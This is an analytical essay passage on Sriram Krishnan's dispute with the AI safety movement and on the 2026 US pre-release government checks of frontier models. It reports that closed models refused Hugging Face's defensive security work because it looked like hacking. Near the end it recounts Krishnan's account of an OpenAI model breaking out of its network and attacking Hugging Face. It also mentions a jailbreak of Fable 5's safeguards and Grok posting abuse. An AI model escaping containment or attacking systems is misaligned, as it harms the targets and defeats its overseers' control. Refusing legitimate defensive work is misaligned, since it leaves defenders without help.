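The evidence so far goes against Krishnan's suggestion that a wider range of forecasters would do better. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, was also too cautious. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

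Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, so he is hardly a neutral judge, though revenue and test scores leave little room for bias. The bigger limitation is that 18 months of benchmarks and sales can't show whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so someone could have been right about every figure Todd scored and still greatly overestimate the probability of one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded to Krishnan that parts of the movement had at times been too fixed on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that forecasters had not always drawn on enough kinds of expertise. Todd's results don't support the worry that this led forecasters to overestimate the pace of progress, but they don't address Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about doom.

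Mowshowitz had dismissed the superforecasters' timelines and risk estimates in 2025 as "Obvious Nonsense", partly because he thought the surveys gave people poor incentives. Yet he showed the humility Krishnan was asking for when he admitted that he would have publicised the results widely if the panels had agreed with him, so their disagreement had to count as some evidence against his view.

### Users, critics and "normal technology"

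Krishnan also urged safety organisations to talk to "people in the real world using, selling, adopting AI". Mowshowitz agreed that many of them should do this more. But he noted that plenty of safety researchers are software engineers who use AI every day, and that today's customers can offer only limited insight into systems that don't exist yet.

Talking to more people might not have the effect Krishnan wanted. The wider public is much less friendly to AI than the people who have chosen to use or sell it. Polls that Mowshowitz discussed found that Americans wanted to hold AI companies liable for a wide range of harmful advice, a standard he thought could make chatbots unworkable. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cited an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The article argued that the movement should take up common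 worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, which it had tended to avoid for fear of drawing attention away from extinction risk. Following this advice would make the movement less insular and probably more troublesome to the administration.

The critics Krishnan named were Narayanan, his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer hostile to the movement. At The Curve, the conference where Clark spoke, Kapoor had just led a panel on how much AI could speed up AI research. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he had cited Narayanan and Kapoor in his last two papers. Mowshowitz was willing to debate both men but not Weiss-Blatt, whom he accused of arguing in bad faith.

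In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy and society, but slowly, as earlier technologies did. An invention has its full effect only after people have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work, and they expect this to take especially long where mistakes are costly. They also think that treating AI as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful at present, and that institutions can shape AI's future rather than the technology determining it. If they are right, governments will have time to respond to problems as they appear, and an emphasis on adoption like Krishnan's makes sense.

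Critics dispute the claim about speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites Grok, the chatbot built into X. In July 2025 an untested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owners took it down and soon put it back, and millions of people kept relying on it for facts. The example shows that companies and users are sometimes far less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or power stations, where regulators can refuse a product and errors lead to lawsuits.

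Ó hÉigeartaigh saw the real disagreement with Krishnan as one between people who expect AI to be a normal technology and those, including the leading AI companies, who expect superintelligence. He argued that governments could prepare for superintelligence without doing much harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Mowshowitz added that the choices become harder if AI is likely to be transformative within about ten years, and that waiting would make them require greater sacrifices.

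By November 2026, the two Princeton researchers' views supported Krishnan's case less than he might have hoped. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argued that human and organisational change would set the pace of AI's effects. They doubted that automating AI research would necessarily lead to superintelligence, and saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. But they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took automated AI research seriously. They also refused to defend the status quo, called for institutional reform, and described society's resilience as the most neglected protection against AI's risks. Someone could share their view and still favour substantial new government activity.

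### PageRank and Moore's law

Krishnan asked his readers to imagine earlier generations treating their inventions as the safety movement treats AI. In 1997, someone could have done a "bio risk uplift study" of PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, and concluded that search threatened mankind. In the 1980s, a field of "microprocessor computational safety" could have predicted doom from Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years. He thought such people could easily have stopped much technological progress and ceded it to America's adversaries.

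The comparison does expose a weakness in some arguments about risk. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a tool than without it. A search engine makes almost anything easier to find, including information about pathogens, so a study in 1997 might well have found some uplift over a library. If any uplift at all justified restrictions, few information technologies would be allowed. A regulator has to know how large the uplift is and what people would lose under the restriction.

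Researchers had already dealt with part of this problem by 2025. In the RAND experiment, the teams without a language model could still search the internet, so the study measured what a language model added to internet search. Some AI tools also do things that a search engine can't. Clark's newsletter had just highlighted research in *Science* that found AI protein-design tools could produce dangerous sequences that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order.

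Mowshowitz mainly replied that "approximately zero" people had raised such alarms about search or microprocessors, whereas many people were worried about AI, some of them long before it worked. That seems right about PageRank but less so about computing power. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, expected computers a million times more powerful by 2030. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity, and proposed giving up some lines of research. The industry carried on, so the episode is poor evidence that a warning can "easily" stop progress. Joy was also worried largely about what faster computers would make possible, including intelligent machines, so his concern was an early form of today's and can't yet count as a false alarm.

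Krishnan would have done better to use Clark's example of nuclear power, a useful technology that fear and strict regulation did hold back. A list of real alarms, with a count of how many proved false, would give some evidence of how far to trust the next one, but imaginary alarms give none.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse with some technologies than with others. Google could alter its rankings if they caused harm, but a developer that releases an open-weight model can't recall the copies. Ó hÉigeartaigh was partly sympathetic to Krishnan on open-weight releases. He thought some future models might be too powerful to release openly, but said it was not at all clear where the threshold lay.

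### Ideology, money and trust

Krishnan concluded that it was "hard to trust policy work" when "there is an ideology you are being sold behind it". Shakeel Hashim, who writes Transformer's weekly newsletter, replied that the same was true of the administration. Krishnan's own programme also rested on strong beliefs, such as that American companies should win as much of the world market as possible. Hashim's newsletter discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. Readers may discount his argument for that reason, but the funding doesn't show whether he is wrong.

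The movement's members agree that AI is dangerous but often disagree about what to do. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI thinks every employee of a leading AI company should quit, while Mowshowitz considers alignment research at Anthropic acceptable. In the week of Krishnan's post, safety advocates were arguing over whether to accept federal preemption of state AI laws in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. The policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged them to make a deal quickly, even if it meant losing their alliance with groups concerned about children and jobs. Hashim called this "a terrible idea" and preferred to accept a much narrower preemption in return for federal transparency rules.

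The organisations that lobby in Washington vary less. In *The Flood*, Leicht described only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups there, dominated by a "narrow strand of tactical thinking" and with every incentive to protect their positions. He expected newly rich employees of AI companies to start giving large sums to policy work within a year and to find few places to put the money. His criticism is close to Krishnan's, but he wants more funders and more organisations, which would probably give the movement more influence.

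Sacks took the argument about money much further in November 2025. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported Sacks's claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind the public's hostility to AI. The phrase resembles Krishnan's "AI safety industrial complex" from the month before, but Krishnan asked whether dependence on one kind of donor had biased a group of experts, while Sacks claimed that donors had manufactured public opinion.

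The best-documented grants fall far short of $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's money for CSET, the 2023 RAND grants and the first Horizon fellows comes to about $126 million, some of it for biosecurity. A full count over many years and several donors would be much higher, and might reach Sacks's figure. But even an accurate total would not show that the spending changed many minds. A Pew survey in October 2025 found more people concerned than excited about AI across 25 countries, which is difficult to attribute to Washington think tanks. Americans also worry about jobs and surveillance, issues the safety movement had long been reluctant to campaign on.

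## 2026: government checks on new models and Krishnan's account after leaving office

In his last months in government, Krishnan helped arrange official checks on AI models before their release. The reason was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026 and kept off general sale because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to those who would have to fix them. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

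Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials on what Mythos could do in both attack and defence before announcing the model. Krishnan later confirmed that the administration knew about the model a week or two before the announcement. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were otherwise bad. The administration was trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and a judge had blocked the label. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products, and the White House was resisting Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

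### The May agreements and the June order

In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Krishnan helped broker the agreement, which allowed 30 days for review. The reviewers worked at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under Biden. Platformer described the change in policy as the quiet revival of an idea that Trump's officials had once mocked.

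Officials were also discussing formally reviewing all powerful new models, and some conservatives objected. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance compared the idea to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration. He argued that pre-approval gives very cautious officials too much power, and quoted two scholars who wrote that fearful regulators demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. Trump withdrew an early version of the executive order over fears for American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

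He signed the final version of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

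### The models held back in June

Ten days later the government used a different power. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models it had launched days earlier. Fable 5 was a consumer model with extra safeguards against misuse. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

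The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security pointed out.

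Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. About 20 organisations got the model on 26 June. OpenAI had tested the model and rated it below the company's highest category of cyber risk. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

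These restrictions did not last long. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and by 8 July the administration had lifted the limits on GPT-5.6. A White House official then denied to Axios that OpenAI had received a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission (*Scoop*, 2026).

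### Krishnan's defence of the checks

Krishnan left office at the end of June and defended the policy in two interviews. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times on 3 July, as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. He said an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress and would never exist under Trump.

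Krishnan gave a fuller account on the Law Disrupted podcast on 28 July, when the host asked whether the administration had reversed itself. He answered that "two things can be true at the exact same time", and that the government could oppose a licensing bureaucracy and still want to protect banks, power grids and hospitals from a model that could break into them. Large technology companies could protect themselves, he said, but a water treatment plant in Indiana might have almost no security budget. He said the checks would cover very few companies and a narrow set of abilities, mainly hacking, and that defenders would see a model perhaps "a few days" before attackers did.

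This is consistent with most of what he had argued in 2025. In October he had objected to California making rules for the whole country and to the safety movement's policy work, which he thought was distorted by a shared ideology. He had not said that governments should ignore a demonstrated danger. Mythos had found flaws in real software, and someone who thinks a 10 percent p(doom) is guesswork can still act on that evidence.

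But his account makes the policy sound milder than it was. The order allows up to 30 days, not just a few days. He also recalled it as promising that America would "never have a regulatory body or a licensing regime", but under the clause, this section of the order merely does not authorise one. Congress could still create a licence, and the Commerce Department had already shown it could take a model off the market by other means.

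When the host asked whether the government could block a release, Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot", saying that companies and officials had the same goals and worked well together. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn two models under a legal order that it publicly disputed. OpenAI's case is closer to his description, because the company agreed to a government request. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, having just seen Anthropic lose its best models, and had said publicly that it disliked the arrangement.

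Krishnan, citing Sacks, also said the government had felt "caught by surprise". Anthropic said it had spent the weeks before Fable's launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others. Both accounts could be true if the officials who acted on 12 June were not the ones who did the testing, but that would suggest poor coordination inside the government more than secrecy by the company.

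He was right that the delays were not comparable to drug approval. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was restricted for about two weeks. His other example of bureaucracy was less accurate. He said that regulators had not approved a nuclear reactor for more than 30 years before Trump's second term. That was true from 1978 until 2012, when they licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Both were running by 2024.

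A licensing agency would at least have published its rules and given companies a way to appeal. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Krishnan objected that this kind of system would need lawyers and take months. The informal system was faster, but it gave officials more discretion. Approving OpenAI's customers one at a time is hard to reconcile with his statement to the Financial Times that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

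The formal framework did not make the system much more open. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went over a draft with the companies in early August but had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September. The hacking tests themselves should stay secret because they could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. That reason does not obviously apply to the rules on who decides, how long they may take and how a company can object.

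### An industry body, foreign regulators and open models

For the longer term, Krishnan liked a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body made up of leading AI companies. He thought the industry was best placed to do the work because it had the talent and computing power. He compared the body to the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which rates films so that the government does not have to. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, instead compared it to FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. No law requires studios to submit films for rating, so a body like the MPAA would be much weaker because AI developers could ignore it.

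The proposal also raises the risk of regulatory capture, which Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing. A group of the largest developers writing standards for their own industry would have more opportunity to burden newcomers than Anthropic had when it supported SB 53, which exempted small companies from most duties. Krishnan would probably answer that the standards would apply to very few models. That limit would help as long as the group's members could not widen the scope later.

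He was much warier of international regulators. He expected them to produce an AI version of Europe's cookie banners, and said it would be a mistake to let "a bunch of bureaucrats" abroad control a technology in which America led. But he wanted allied countries and their AI companies to take part in the industry body.

Krishnan based his case for open-weight models on an incident from the week before the podcast. He said an OpenAI model had broken out of the company's network and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. By his account, Hugging Face tried to use the leading closed models to defend itself, but they refused because the work looked like hacking, and a Chinese open-weight model succeeded instead. He concluded that closed models refused too much and that America needed better open ones.

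That is a real drawback of caution, and it affected the defenders. But the same story supports the people he had criticised. He described it as perhaps one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, a danger "that people have long talked about", and most of those people belonged to the AI safety movement. The June order would cover such a model only if its hacking ability passed the threshold, and it does not address whether a model will stay under its developer's control.

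### Whether SB 1047 would have banned open models

Krishnan defended federal preemption on the podcast by pointing to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He said the bill had "essentially tried to ban open source across the country". He argued that open models would have been "de facto illegal" because the chief executives of AI companies would have had "personal criminal liability" for what happened.

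The bill that reached Newsom had no criminal penalties. An earlier version required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had complied, so someone who knowingly lied in the certificate could have faced prosecution. The legislature removed the perjury provision in August 2024, before the final vote. Even the earlier version would not have made executives criminally liable for a stranger's misuse of their model.

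The final bill relied on the state attorney general to bring civil lawsuits against developers. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages and an order to stop the violation.

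Most open models would not have come under the bill. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who modified such a model would have become responsible for the result only after spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open-weight model at the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the main threshold. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies of a covered model that they controlled, so they would not have had to recall weights that others had downloaded.

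Critics still had good reason to worry about future, larger open models. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent its model, and versions that others made from it, from causing or helping to cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Anyone with an open model's weights can train away its safeguards, often cheaply, and nobody knew what a court would accept as reasonable care in that case. A cautious company might have kept its biggest models closed, and startups and universities would then have lost access to them, although the bill placed no duties on those users. The effect would have been national because no developer would want to give up the California market.

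Krishnan could fairly have said that SB 1047 might discourage the release of the most powerful open models. He was wrong about criminal liability, and calling the bill a ban on open source was a large exaggeration.

### What turned the public against AI

In 2025 Sacks said that money from the safety movement was behind the public's hostility to AI. By the summer of 2026 that hostility was causing trouble for the industry. Local opposition had halted at least 75 data-centre projects in the first three months of the year, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch, reported by the Financial Times and cited by PYMNTS.

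Local campaigns against data centres are mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land use. People can object to all of these without having heard of superintelligence. Krishnan said the administration's proposed national law covered what he called "the four Cs": creators' rights, communities near data centres, children's safety, and censorship or bias. Extinction is not on that list, which suggests that officials did not think talk of it was the main source of public anger.

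Fear of catastrophe may still have added to the hostility. The movement's warnings have probably frightened some people, who may then be less willing to accept a data centre nearby. Data Center Watch also found that a majority of Americans support tough regulation of AI, according to PYMNTS. But that finding doesn't show why people dislike AI, or how much advocates influenced them compared with films, news about real hacking incidents, or AI companies' own statements.

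Some people in Washington instead told the Financial Times that the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation had fed the backlash. Amodei offered a third explanation in August, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced. He thought the distrust went back decades and that cheerful marketing would not fix it. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Each explanation suits the person giving it, including Amodei's, since critics had been blaming companies like his for frightening people. The evidence on data centres fits Amodei's explanation and the deregulation theory better than it fits Sacks's, but settling the matter would take a survey of opponents' reasons.

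### September to November 2026

Worry about AI risk reached a much larger audience after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon had spent three years helping to build AI models, working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 Krishnan had urged the AI safety movement to listen to a broader base of engineers, and Coxon was an engineer who made the movement's central claim.

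The attention also brought new criticism of the movement. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argued that the community behind much of AI safety had a history of abusive experiments, "race science" and sympathy for autocracy, and that this history mattered now that its former members were asking for the public's trust. The essay is more about conduct than technical judgement, but Duncan, like Krishnan, doubted that such a close-knit group could check itself.

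The government's language became harsher while its policy moved closer to what safety advocates wanted. Mathur (2026) recounted in *P(doom)* that an X account linked to the Department of War posted on 16 September that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Two weeks later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact that included independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. Safety advocates had long asked for outside audits, though they generally wanted a law to require them.

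Anthropic went public on 19 November. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complained that the IPO had made some effective altruists on the company's staff extremely rich. If they give much of that money to AI policy groups, as Leicht had expected, a larger share of the movement's funding will come from people whose fortunes depend on one AI company. That would make Krishnan's question about funding more pressing than when he asked it.

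In June Krishnan had planned to start an outside institution for AI policy, but by October he was returning to investment. The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* reported that month that he was raising money to invest in established AI companies. He would be the only general partner and would favour American firms in national security and cybersecurity, particularly those that could work with the government, according to *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 金融界. He hoped to begin investing by the end of the year. The fund would give him a financial stake in the policies he had helped to write, including the decision to focus the government's checks on hacking. He had publicly defended that decision before anyone reported the fund, and there is no sign that one led to the other. But he had asked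 safety researchers to explain how their funding affected their judgement, and they could now reasonably ask him the same.
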